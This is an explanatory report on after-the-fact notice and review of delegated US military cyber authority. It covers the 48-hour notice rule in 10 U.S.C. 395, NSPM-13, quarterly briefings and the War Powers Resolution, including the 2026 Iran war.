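# After-the-fact notification and review of delegated operational authority

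## Standing authority and the duties that come with it

Standing authority is advance permission to carry out a class of operations without asking again for each one. Governments grant it to military commands, intelligence agencies and emergency services, mostly for practical reasons. An attack can do its damage before a minister has read the first briefing, some operations work only while very few people know of them, and no head of government can weigh every small decision a large organisation makes. In return, governments and legislatures impose duties that apply afterwards. The organisation may have to tell a named overseer what it did, open its files to an auditor, seek renewal when the permission expires, or ask an outside body to approve an urgent act once the urgency has passed.

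People have long disagreed about how much these duties restrain those who hold the authority, and the prospect of software that acts faster than its operators can follow has made the disagreement more urgent. US military cyber operations are a good place to start because published statutes grant most of the authority for them, and the authority granted elsewhere caused a long dispute.

### How the Pentagon got its permission

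U.S. Cyber Command defends American military networks and operates against foreign ones. C4ISRNET reported in *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020) that under the Obama administration, offensive and defensive operations outside US networks needed the president's approval.

A legal doubt slowed things further. Officials could not agree whether a secret cyber operation was covert action, meaning an operation designed to hide the government's role, or a "traditional military activity." A separate American statute requires a formal presidential finding for covert action but does not cover traditional military activities. *Affirming the authority of the Secretary of Defense to conduct military activities* (2018), a statement from the members of Congress who settled the final text of the 2018 defense act, says that as a result, outside areas of active hostilities,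 the Pentagon could propose only operations that it could run openly, from infrastructure that others could trace to it. The statement criticizes this limit as far too narrow and accuses the executive branch of having "squandered years" in deliberation.

Their remedy was to expand 10 U.S.C. 394, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to prepare for cyber operations in defence of the United States and its allies and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them. Congress affirmed that this includes operations short of hostilities and operations in places where no hostilities are occurring. A clandestine cyber operation now counts as a traditional military activity, so it needs no finding. But section 394 authorises no specific operation. Someone must still give the order, and the section leaves open who. In exchange, Congress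 asked for a quarterly briefing to the congressional defense committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses), and the negotiators wrote that they intended "rigorous oversight" of clandestine operations.

Section 1642 of the same act is narrower in its targets and more direct. It applies once the "National Command Authority" determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people, including attempts to influence American elections. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) takes the Authority to mean the president and the Secretary of Defense. The Authority may then authorise the Secretary, acting through Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional action" in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter the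 attacks. On that wording, one determination can support many operations, with no return to Congress between them. Deeks, a law professor, likens the section to a very narrow authorisation for the use of military force. The section has no end date, but it requires notices to the defense committees, quarterly reports on what Cyber Command did, and an annual report to a wider set of committees on the attacks that US forces observed.

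Congress has since expanded the range of permitted targets. A 2022 provision lets the president authorise Cyber Command to act against any foreign power that runs such a campaign against the government or the country's critical infrastructure. A 2023 provision lets the Secretary conduct detection, monitoring and "other operations" in cyberspace against Mexican criminal organisations that traffic drugs, people or weapons across the southern border. Neither provision adds its own reporting duty; both refer back to section 394.

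None of these statutes specifies who in the executive branch may approve a particular operation. President Trump addressed this in 2018 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is classified. It came out of a review led by the National Security Council and aimed at making Cyber Command more effective, according to Hudson Institute's *NSPM-13 and the Future of Cyber Warfare* (2022). In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's General Counsel, said that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations. That single sentence is the fullest official description of the memorandum. Lawfare, a national-security law site, described the framework as internal rules on when commanders may use cyber capabilities without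 seeking the president's approval.

Later administrations have been less sure of the delegation. The Biden administration opened an interagency review of it, as PubKGroup reported in *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* lists NSPM-13 among the policies that Trump's second administration planned to re-examine.

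### Control before the act and control after it

Lawyers call control before an act, such as approvals and limits, *ex ante*, and control after it, such as notice, review and sanctions, *ex post*. An ex ante power can be blunt and effective. In 2013 Parliament voted down the British government's request to approve military action in Syria. In 2018 the government struck Syrian chemical weapons sites without consulting Parliament first, so members could only respond afterwards.

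Standing authority shifts ex ante control from individual acts to classes of acts, and from people outside the organisation to people inside it. Pentagon lawyers still review a proposed cyber operation before launch. According to Ney, they ask what the objective is, where the target is, what effects the operation will have, and whether those effects will reach civilians or public services. But these lawyers work for the department that wants to act, and under NSPM-13 the White House no longer has to agree to each operation.

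A more recent American programme keeps the older arrangement of requiring approval before each operation, although the government's own command can work from a delegation. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted private companies hack foreign criminal networks under government control. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) sets out the terms. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department's side and one from Homeland Security's, must approve and direct each operation in writing before a company can act, and they cannot approve one likely to cause death or serious injury. A company that finds it has hit an American system by mistake must stop and report at once. Each company must also keep a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract, and pass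 a review at least once a year to stay in the programme.

### Four duties

**Notice** is a duty to tell a named overseer that an operation took place. The department that acted must usually give notice within hours or days. The Secretary of Defense has 48 hours to notify Congress of a sensitive military cyber operation, and the French executive has three days to notify the National Assembly of a forcible intervention abroad. Giving notice is not a request for permission, and it gives the recipient no new power. The French Assembly can debate the intervention but does not vote on it at that stage, and an American committee can respond only with the powers it already had.

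**Review** means examining conduct after the fact. In American agencies the reviewer is often an inspector general, an official inside the agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. Reviews tend to arrive months, sometimes years, after the events. The reviewer can gather documents, question people and recommend changes, but cannot order a commander to do anything.

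**Expiry** works through a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is the only one of the four duties under which a power ends if the legislature does nothing. A time limit can also apply to a single operation. In France, for example, an intervention needs the Assembly's authorisation to continue past four months.

**Retrospective approval** is an outside body's decision, made after an urgent act, on whether the act may stand or continue. German law generally requires parliament's consent before the government sends armed forces abroad. In imminent danger the government may deploy them without prior consent, but it must then promptly ask parliament for approval, and a refusal ends the deployment. Parliament can therefore veto a deployment only if it is still under way when parliament votes.

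### When a duty disciplines

A duty can exist on paper, and officials can comply with it perfectly, without anybody behaving differently. It disciplines conduct if it does at least one of the following:

- (a) it deters someone from acting in the first place;
- (b) it stops or reverses an act that is still continuing;
- (c) it changes the rules for the next act;
- (d) it brings consequences for a person.

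If it does none of these, it records.

A school caretaker, for example, may be allowed to call out a plumber at night and spend up to £500 without ringing the head teacher. The caretaker must leave a note by eight the next morning, the bursar checks the invoices each term, the permission lapses every summer, and the governors must approve any repair that will take more than a day. Suppose a pipe bursts one night and the caretaker calls a plumber. If the head files the note and nobody looks at it again, it serves only as a record. If the caretaker avoids a cousin's overpriced firm because the bursar will see the bill, the invoice check has deterred a misuse of the permission. If the head arrives at eight, finds the plumber digging up the playground and sends him home, the note has allowed the head to stop work that was still under way. The bursar might instead persuade the head to cut the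 limit to £300 for future repairs, or the caretaker might have to pay back any excess.

The head could stop the digging only because it was still under way at eight. If the plumber had finished at three, the same note, delivered just as promptly, could have affected only the next repair or the caretaker's job. The length of the act therefore matters as much as the speed of the notice. The £500 limit works differently because it applies at two in the morning, when everyone who might object is asleep.

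Deterrence is the hardest of the four effects to find evidence for. An operation that a commander quietly dropped leaves little trace, and officials have good reason to say that they take oversight into account. A record still has some value, because someone has to learn about conduct before they can change a rule or discipline a person over it.

### The fight to see NSPM-13

Congress needs to see the rules that governed an operation to judge it, but for well over a year it could not see them. MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy* reports that in February 2019 the chairman and the senior Republican of the House Armed Services Committee, along with both leaders of its emerging-threats subcommittee, wrote to the president to ask for NSPM-13. These members had clearance to read classified information. The White House told Roll Call that it kept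 Congress "appropriately informed" of cyber operations through briefings and documents.

That July, Mac Thornberry, the committee's senior Republican, said that the Obama administration had shared its equivalent rules and that the White House counsel had now agreed to follow that precedent (C4ISRNET, *Will Congress finally see withheld cyber documents*, 2019). The document had still not arrived in December, when Congress wrote a demand for it into the annual defense act, with a 30-day deadline. The House committee first read it in March 2020. Jim Langevin, the Democrat who had led the effort, said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place", but complained that it had taken over 17 months. He also said he would keep pressing for measures of success beyond the number of operations conducted, which suggests that much of what Congress had been getting was a count of operations.

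The same defense act contains a more lasting requirement, in a section also numbered 1642. Whenever the president delegates authority over cyber operations to the Secretary, the Secretary must now notify the two Armed Services committees in writing within 15 days. Within 15 days of approving a concept of operations under such a delegation, he must also report it to them, with its objectives, the activities it allows and a list of the countries where it applies. Congress can therefore learn of an authority before anyone has used it.

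Under the four-part test, Congress changed the rules, but only those on reporting. Langevin did not claim that Congress had changed the memorandum or any operation. Congress also needed a statute to get the memorandum, although the previous administration had shared its equivalent rules, so the episode is rather weak evidence that a committee can achieve much by asking.

### Two starting positions

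The first argument for standing authority is speed. Ney argued that the Pentagon must develop, review and approve cyber operations at "warp-speed", because American strategy depends on continuous contact with adversaries outside US networks. He cited the view of General Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, that a force defending inside its own networks has already lost the initiative. The leaders of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US cyber-policy commission, made a similar case in a letter to President Biden, published by WisPolitics as *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*. They wrote that Congress had wanted the country to be "more agile and forward" in offensive cyber operations. On this view, defenders will lose if they must wait for approval that attackers don't need, so accountability should come after the operation.

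The argument is strong, but it conflates two kinds of delay. Congress complained in 2018 about years of disputes between departments, and moving approval from the president to the Secretary or a commander helps with that. It doesn't help with attacks that unfold faster than a person can react, which Deeks gives as a main reason states will rely on autonomous cyber tools. Even a commander with full authority is too slow to stop those attacks, so the software itself must be authorized to act.

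The opposing position is that review after the fact may not check power at all. Deeks describes the commitment of troops as a one-way ratchet, because once soldiers are in the field, a vote to withdraw them looks weak or unpatriotic. A legislature that first votes after the fact therefore has far less leverage than one that votes before. Secrecy makes the problem worse. In *Cyber Checks and Balances*, Gil describes how the US National Security Agency found out about a flaw in Windows and kept it for its own use instead of telling Microsoft. Hackers stole the resulting tool and released it, and two attacks built on it, WannaCry and NotPetya, hit hundreds of thousands of computers in over 150 countries. The agency's decision was to stockpile a weapon, not to conduct an operation under section 394, but it shows that a secret choice can have widespread effects before any outsider has a chance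 to object. Gil adds that technology companies, the design of networks, international law and foreign governments all constrain what a state can do in cyberspace, but he does not think they do so reliably enough to replace lawmakers and judges.

The ratchet may be weaker for cyber operations than for troop deployments. Deeks notes that legislators face less political difficulty in condemning an action that ended quickly or put few soldiers on the ground, and most cyber operations fit that description. She also cites the legal scholars Goldsmith and Waxman, who observe that cyberattacks draw less scrutiny from Congress and the public because so few people see them. Legislators must still learn of an operation before they can condemn it.

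## The 48-hour notice of sensitive military cyber operations

Congress receives its fastest routine notice of a military cyber operation under 10 U.S.C. 395. The requirement began as a bill from Mac Thornberry, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, the committee's senior Democrat, and the two leaders of its emerging-threats subcommittee. Federal News Network reported that lawmakers felt somewhat uninformed about military action in cyberspace. Thornberry acknowledged that the reports would involve capabilities and operations that the Pentagon regards as highly sensitive. Congress enacted the requirement in December 2017. *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020), by the law professor Chesney, describes it as nearly identical to an older rule for operations that kill or capture individuals.

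### Who must tell whom, and by when

Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing of any sensitive military cyber operation "promptly" and no later than 48 hours "following such operation". These four committees do not include the intelligence committees, which hear about covert action.

The Secretary also writes the procedures for complying, and must tell the committees at least 14 days before he changes them. These procedures are probably important because they can settle questions the statute leaves open, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published them. The committees must have adequate safeguards for the information they receive.

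A separate rule applies to leaks. If someone discloses a sensitive operation without authorisation, the Secretary must ensure, as far as practicable, that the committees are told immediately. They can be told by phone, but a written notice signed by the Secretary or his designee must follow within 48 hours of the call.

It is hard to tell when the ordinary 48 hours begin for a long operation. The starting point hardly matters for an attack that wipes a server in nine minutes. But suppose Cyber Command breaks into a foreign army's supply system in March, waits, and then corrupts a few delivery records every day from July to October. The clock might start with the first corrupted record, start again with each one, or start only when the operation ends in October. The words "following such operation" best fit the October reading, under which the longer an operation runs, the later Congress must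 be notified. "Promptly" favors earlier notice, but it governs how fast the Secretary must act once there is something to report.

The March break-in raises a different problem, because the committees would probably get no notice in March however the 48-hour deadline is interpreted. Ali (2019), a Marine Corps lawyer, argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the new duty would not cover the groundwork in foreign networks that comes before a conventional operation, which the military calls operational preparation of the environment. Ali was writing about an earlier version of the section, but the current wording supports the same conclusion. It covers only an action "intended to achieve a cyber effect", and a hidden foothold arguably has no effect until someone uses it.

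### Which operations count

An operation is a "sensitive military cyber operation" only if it passes three tests, which concern who conducts it, whom it targets, and how risky it is.

The notice requirement applies only to operations carried out by the armed forces of the United States. It does not cover operations by the CIA, by an ally who uses an American tool, or by the private companies in the August 2026 hacking programme.

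The target must be a foreign terrorist organization or a country, including the country's armed forces and its proxy forces "located elsewhere". The United States must also either not be in hostilities with that target or not have publicly acknowledged them. The exemption for war therefore applies only to hostilities that the United States has publicly acknowledged.

"Hostilities" here means what it means in the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 statute on sending forces into combat, and the executive branch reads the word narrowly. Chesney recalls that Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that American airstrikes in Libya in 2011 did not amount to hostilities, because the mission was limited, American casualties were very unlikely, escalation was unlikely, and the military means were modest. This reading normally spares presidents the duties in the Resolution, but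 under section 395 it gives them more to report, because the fewer conflicts count as hostilities, the more cyber operations require a notice. An administration that took Koh's view of a future air campaign would have to keep sending notices throughout it for cyber operations that also met the risk test.

The risk test needs a medium or high rating on at least one of five measures:

- the estimate of collateral effects, meaning harm to systems or people other than the target;
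- the intelligence gain or loss, for instance if an attack would expose an access that spies are using;
- the probability of political retaliation, according to the political-military assessment in the plan for the operation;
- the probability of detection, when the operation is supposed to stay hidden;
- the collateral effects that result.

If none of these applies, the operation still passes if the Secretary determines that it is an appropriate matter to report.

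Four of the five measures are forecasts or planning judgments. The other, the collateral effects that "result", appears to measure what actually happened, since otherwise it would only repeat the estimate at the top of the list. On that reading, an operation that planners rated as safe can still require a notice once it goes wrong. A Pentagon lawyer could object that the statute applies to an operation "determined to" result in such effects, which can be determined in advance, but that would be an odd way to read a duty that applies after the event.

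The section doesn't define "medium", and apart from the assessment of retaliation it doesn't specify who does the rating. In practice the ratings must come from the department that owes the notice. This is the weakest point in the definition, because a planner can remove the duty by entering "low" five times, without anyone outside the department having to agree. The duty then returns only if the Secretary restores it or the operation goes visibly wrong.

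Two exceptions apply even if an operation passes all three tests. The Secretary need not report a training exercise if every nation where the effects will occur has consented, or a covert action, which has its own reporting statute. The covert-action exception is probably small, because Chesney reads the 2018 change to section 394 as taking every deniable military cyber operation out of that category. The 48-hour notice is thus part of Congress's replacement for covert-action oversight, but the replacement provides less oversight. According to Lawfare, the covert-action rules require the president's authorisation, which tends to bring other departments into the decision, and section 395 has no equivalent.

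### How Congress moved the boundary

Congress has amended the section three times. The 2018 amendment only moved the text from section 130j to section 395 and corrected a cross-reference. The other two changed which operations count as sensitive military cyber operations.

The original definition, still reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 395. Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, had no risk test. It covered any offensive operation that the armed forces intended to have effects outside a place where they were involved in hostilities. Defensive operations counted only if they took place outside the Pentagon's own networks and aimed to defeat an "ongoing or imminent threat". In December 2019 Congress deleted that condition, so any defensive operation could count. Chesney remarks that the language on offence and defence no longer narrows the definition, because every operation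 is one or the other.

The 2019 amendment widened the duty to notify for defensive operations, but it also introduced the five risk ratings. Under the wording that applied from 2019 to 2021, which PocketLaw's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* reproduces, an operation required a notice only if it had a medium or high rating and effects outside a war zone. The amendment therefore ended the notice requirement for low-risk offensive operations in countries at peace with the United States. Chesney's summary of the duty, published seven months later, omits the ratings and so makes the duty sound broader than it was.

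Congress wanted more information but narrowed its own notification rule, probably because of a dispute with the Pentagon. In June 2019 the House Armed Services Committee was drafting the change as section 1621 of its *H.R. 2500* (2019). FCW's *House committee pushes for a window into cyberwar* (2019) quoted the committee's complaint that the Pentagon's definition and threshold for these notices were "not aligned with the intent of the committee". The 2017 text contained no threshold beyond the definition itself, so the Pentagon had apparently been applying one of its own. If so, Congress replaced a broad rule that the Pentagon was interpreting narrowly with a narrower rule that wrote the thresholds into law. The committees may well have received more notices as a result, but there are no public figures to confirm this.

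The amendment of January 2021 replaced the definition again. It gave the Secretary the power to add operations to the list, and it made the test depend on who the target is rather than where it is. This reverses the result in some fairly ordinary cases. If Cyber Command attacked a server that the Islamic State rents in a neutral country while American forces were openly fighting the group in Syria, the old test would require notice to the committees because the neutral country is outside the war zone. The current test would not, because the United States has acknowledged that it is fighting the Islamic State. An attack on a Russian proxy force inside Syria during the same campaign would have the opposite results. The old test exempted it because it was in a war zone, and the current test covers it because the United States is not in hostilities with Russia.

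The new test is better suited to networks, where a server's location may have little to do with whose server it is. But for criminal targets, it covers less than the old one did. A criminal gang operates somewhere, so the test of place could cover an attack on it, but a gang is not a country and is usually not a terrorist organization. Army Times' *Which NDAA cyber provisions have the most impact for DoD* (2020) presented the amendment, perhaps as intended, as part of a larger oversight framework, in a bill that also removed a $75 million cap on Cyber Command's purchasing.

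### Three invented operations

Suppose Cyber Command wipes the servers that schedule fuel deliveries for a foreign navy in peacetime. The armed forces are acting against a country outside hostilities, so whether notice is due depends on the risk test. If planners saw a medium chance of retaliation, the Secretary must send the four committees written notice within 48 hours. If they rated every risk as low and nothing went wrong, he need not notify them. But if the same servers also ran a commercial port, and the port shuts for two days, the operation had at least medium collateral effects on any sensible scale. On the better reading, notice is then due despite the low ratings.

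In a similar real operation in the summer of 2019, Chesney recounts, Cyber Command disrupted Iranian systems after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and the response proved de-escalatory. The White House was reportedly considering missile strikes at the time. One planner might have rated the chance of retaliation as high because the two countries were in a crisis, and another as low because a cyber operation was the mildest choice available. Under the current text, such a judgment could decide whether Congress hears of a similar operation within two days.

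If the United States carries out the same strike during an acknowledged war with the country whose navy owns the servers, the strike fails the target test and no notice is due, however high the risks. The Secretary's power to add operations doesn't change this, because it can only substitute for a risk rating. He can still choose to tell the committees.

The uncertain cases lie between peace and open war. If the president announces a bombing campaign but his lawyers deny that it amounts to hostilities, notice is still due. If the fighting is with one country and the cyber attack passes through another country's servers, whether notice is due depends on whom the planners intended to affect. An attack on the enemy that accidentally damages a neutral country's network would probably not require notice.

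If Cyber Command destroyed the servers of a ransomware gang that had locked the computers of several American hospitals, the 48-hour notice would not apply on a plain reading, because the gang is neither a country nor a terrorist organization. The notice might apply if the State Department had designated the gang as a terrorist organization. Notice of operations against the Mexican criminal organizations that Congress let the Pentagon target in 2023 may therefore depend on a list that the State Department keeps for other purposes.

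A hacking gang with government ties is harder to classify. The statute covers a country's "proxy forces" if they are "located elsewhere", which fits a militia abroad but is a poor fit for hackers working in their own country. Such hackers could arguably count as part of the country itself, or as private citizens whom the government finds useful. In 2018 Cyber Command disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm that spread propaganda during the 2016 American election. The rule at the time covered an offensive operation with effects in Russia regardless of the target. Today, lawyers would first have to decide whether the troll farm counted as part of Russia, a proxy force or neither.

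The wording of section 395 fits even less well when the target is software that nobody controls. Suppose that a self-copying program has spread across rented machines in a dozen countries after its makers lost control of it, and Cyber Command takes over the machines to delete it. The intended effect is against the program rather than any country, although the operation may disrupt computers in all twelve. A cautious Secretary might report the operation anyway, but section 395 does not appear to require it.

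### The neighbouring duties

Three other sections of Title 10 fill some of these gaps. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours when the Pentagon uses a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved the capability for that use under international law. Like section 395, it exempts training exercises and covert actions, but it has no exemption for war, no risk test and no limit on the kind of target. It could therefore cover the wartime strike and the attack on the gang. However, the section does not define a weapon, so a tool that deletes a rogue program may not count as one. Using a capability that no military department has approved also does not trigger the notice, although Congress presumably has more reason to worry about an unapproved weapon.

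Section 395 was modelled on an older rule, section 130f, also in the U.S. Code. Section 130f covers operations to kill or capture particular people, operations in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, and operations to free someone held by hostile foreign forces. Congress originally required only prompt notice and added the 48-hour deadline in 2016. The first version exempted theatres of major hostilities, a later one exempted Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq instead, and in 2021 Congress removed that exemption too. Section 395 does not require notice of a cyberattack in an acknowledged war, even though a raid in the same war now requires notice under section 130f.

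The quarterly briefing required by section 484 of the U.S. Code is the broadest and slowest of the four duties. The Pentagon's policy chief, the head of Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or people from their offices, must brief the committees on all offensive and all significant defensive cyber operations of the previous quarter, including clandestine ones.

| Section | What triggers it | When Congress hears | Exempt in an acknowledged war? | Does the law prescribe the content? |
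|---|---|---|---|---|
| 395 | A cyber operation against a country or terrorist organization that passes the risk test | Within 48 hours after the operation | Yes | No |
| 396 | Use of an approved cyber capability as a weapon | Within 48 hours after the use | No | No, though quarterly notices must give the results of legal reviews |
| 130f | Killing or capturing particular people, self-defence, defence of partners, freeing captives | Within 48 hours after the operation | No, since 2021 | No |
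| 484 | All offensive and significant defensive cyber operations | In a quarterly briefing | No | Yes |

All three invented operations should appear in the quarterly briefing, assuming that deleting the rogue program counts as offensive or significant. But an operation on January 1 belongs in the briefing covering January to March, so the committees may not hear of it until April or later. The briefing is also the committees' best chance to check whether the Pentagon is meeting its other duties. A staff member who learns in April of an offensive operation in January can ask why no notice arrived at the time and who rated the operation as low risk.

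### What the text leaves out

Section 395 does not prescribe what a notice must contain, so a single sentence with a date and a country would arguably comply. For the quarterly briefings, by contrast, Congress asks for a separate account from each command, any new delegations of authority, legal issues, the main operational challenges, and a measure of the force's readiness, together with a classified summary and an unclassified memorandum. Requiring less in the notice may be reasonable, since nobody can produce a full account of a complicated attack in two days, but the section does not require a fuller report later either.

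A late or missing notice carries no penalty. The section also gives the committees no power to stop, reverse or delay an operation, and requires them only to protect the notices they receive. One clause states that the section provides no new authority and does not alter the War Powers Resolution. Compliance therefore depends on the Pentagon's lawyers and on whatever pressure the committees can apply by other means.

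The section also sets no point at which a continuing operation counts as over. It could have required a notice at the first effect and another every 30 days, or treated any operation as complete after a week for reporting purposes. Without such a rule, an official who doesn't want to report an operation can truthfully say that it isn't over. The quarterly briefing limits how long an official can put off reporting, because section 394 requires the Secretary to brief the committees on operations "occurring" during the previous quarter, which seems to include those still under way.

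### What outsiders know about compliance

The 48-hour notices are usually secret, and no public count of them seems to exist. The unclassified memorandum that accompanies each quarterly briefing would be a natural place for a count, but section 484 does not require one.

The committee's 2019 complaint, the best public evidence, shows that within 18 months of the duty's creation, the members who had pushed for it thought the Pentagon was applying it differently from how they had intended. It does not show that anyone broke the law. The Pentagon may have followed its own procedures exactly, and the committee objected to where those procedures drew the line. Congressional concern about the Pentagon's reporting predates section 395. Ali cites a 2009 House report in which a committee worried about the blurred distinction between CIA intelligence-gathering and the military's clandestine operations,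 and hoped the Pentagon would report more fully in future.

The committees also appear to have found notices of individual operations insufficient even when they received them. In C4ISRNET's *DoD cyber ops are changing and so is oversight* (2019), a committee staff member said members wanted to know what authority the president had delegated at the time he delegated it, and "not just whether an operation occurs". The committee also wanted a written annual account of the previous year's cyber operations. The White House objected to the proposal on delegated authority, according to the headline of C4ISRNET's *White House objects to new cyber proposal from Congress* (2019), but Congress enacted a version of it that December as the 15-day notice of delegations.

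Chesney is more optimistic about the system as a whole. He thinks transparency rules encourage care because officials know that someone outside their own circle will learn what they did. In extreme cases, he thinks, the rules might also allow an outsider to step in. He calls the legal framework "surprisingly robust" for its age, but he writes that finding out how well the rules work would require extensive interviews with the people who apply them. No public study of that kind seems to have followed. His claim about deterrence is plausible, and the risk test may even strengthen it, since a planner who wants to avoid a notice could design a less risky operation. But the planner could also record a lower risk estimate for the same operation, and nothing on the public record shows which happens more often.

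### The 2026 act and the 2027 bill

The definition from January 2021 was still in force in the August 2025 edition of the code, and the defense act for fiscal year 2026 probably did not change it. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers selected provisions of the act, and none of them amends section 395, 396 or 484. One bars the Pentagon from spending money to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander, which suggests that Congress was more concerned with who holds the authority than with how quickly it is told when that authority is used.

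The cyber subcommittee's May 2026 draft of the fiscal year 2027 bill, in House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, also lists no change to the notice or the briefings, though the full House, the Senate and their negotiators can all add to a defense bill after that stage. The draft would create a Pentagon programme to report, track and remedy incidents involving artificial intelligence, including incidents during operations. It would also require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that influence decisions about the use of force, with requirements for human involvement and auditable records. If Congress enacts the incident programme, an AI incident during a low-risk cyber operation could require a report inside the Pentagon even though section 395 requires no notice to Congress.

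## What Congress can do once it has been told

A cyber notice usually reaches the four defense committees as a classified document, so only their members and a few cleared staff can act on it. They can question the Pentagon, call officials to a closed briefing or hearing, and complain to the Secretary. If the answers don't satisfy them, they can try to withhold money or change the law, which takes majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature.

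No public record traces a single cyber notice along this path, but most notices probably get no further than a briefing. One reason is that secrecy prevents a member who dislikes an operation from explaining the objection to voters, or to most of the colleagues whose votes a new law would need. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But each chamber can punish its own members, and the Pentagon will likely tell a committee less if it leaks.

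Staff are also scarce. Many members' personal aides lack the clearance, and the committee staff who have it must also work through the annual defense bills. To question a "low" rating for the risk of detection, someone has to understand how the target could have detected the attack. Deeks urges legislatures to build their own technical expertise for this work.

Committee boundaries further limit who sees the notices. Presidential reports of hostilities go to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees, which also handle resolutions to withdraw forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025). Neither those committees nor the intelligence committees are on the list for cyber notices. The members who know most about how an ally is likely to react, or about a spying operation that an attack might expose, may therefore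 never see the notice.

### The 60-day clock

The War Powers Resolution has required 48-hour reports since 1973, and most of them are public, so there is a long record for judging what prompt reporting can achieve. Congress passed the resolution over President Nixon's veto, after the Vietnam War and a bombing campaign in Cambodia that the administration had hidden from Congress.

The president must report within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities, sending them into a foreign country equipped for combat, or substantially enlarging a combat-equipped force already there. Each report must give the circumstances, the legal authority, and the estimated scope and duration of the involvement. Only actual or imminent hostilities trigger a deadline. The president then has 60 days to obtain authorisation from Congress and must otherwise withdraw, although he can take another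 30 days if the troops' safety requires it. The deadline applies even if he fails to report the hostilities. On paper this is a strong rule, because the operation must end if Congress does nothing.

The Resolution also let Congress order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president does not sign. The Supreme Court undermined this power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House had used a similar power to overrule the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, remain in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights or duties only through a measure that passes both chambers and goes to the president, who can veto it.

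Congress responded by creating a fast procedure in the Senate for joint resolutions, which do go to the president. A president who wants to continue a war will veto one, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) calls this a complete inversion of the Constitution, under which a president needs a majority in Congress to start a war. In 2019 both chambers voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, but President Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him.

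The automatic clock survived *Chadha*, but presidents rarely concede that it has started. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* counts 168 reports from 1975 to March 2017, only one of which cited the hostilities clause. President Ford sent that report in 1975 after American forces went to rescue the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the fighting was over by the time he reported it. Congress once started the clock itself, with a 1983 law declaring that the clause had applied to American forces in Lebanon since August 29. The same law authorised them to stay for 18 months.

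*War Powers Resolution Reporting* (Bridgeman 2020) gives a more generous count, based on 105 unclassified reports filed by the end of 2019. It covers fewer reports, probably because it leaves out the periodic updates that presidents must send at least every six months. The study applied the executive branch's own narrow reading of "hostilities" and found that 38 reports should have started the 60-day clock. In 17 of those cases, the action lasted only a day or two, so there was nothing left to stop when Congress heard of it. In 20 of the other 21, the report gave no useful estimate of when the fighting would end. Most said only that forces would stay until they had finished the mission. The next compulsory update may not arrive until four months after the 60 days have run out.

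Presidents have also found ways to keep fighting past the deadline. During the Tanker War of 1987–88, when American and Iranian forces clashed repeatedly in the Persian Gulf, the Reagan administration reported six separate incidents and declared the later ones closed, as if each had its own 60 days. In November 2025 the Trump administration argued that its bombing of alleged drug boats did not amount to hostilities, because drones carried out most of the strikes and the boats' crews could not endanger Americans. It had reported the same kind of strike to Congress that September. By that argument, hardly any cyber operation could count as hostilities, since the operators may be working safely from Maryland.

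### Iran, 2026

Several attempts in Congress to restrain the second Trump administration had already failed. A Senate measure on Iran failed in June 2025. A resolution on Venezuela failed by one vote in January 2026, after American forces had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Trump had filed a report, according to the National Constitution Center's *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context* (2026).

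On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump reported the attack to Congress on March 2, within the deadline. His report did not address why he had acted without authorisation (Manes, *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*, 2026). Congress then voted against requiring him to seek authorisation, although nearly half of members supported the requirement (Council on Foreign Relations, *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War*, 2026).

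The 60 days ran out on May 1, and that day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on April 7. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reported that the United States was still blockading Iranian ports and had more than 50,000 service members in the region. The navy had also fired on a ship and seized it on April 19, as Just Security noted, so the letter's claim that there had been no exchange of fire is hard to accept. Bridgeman and her co-authors at Just Security are firm critics of the administration's legal position, but their objection rests mainly on events that the Pentagon itself described.

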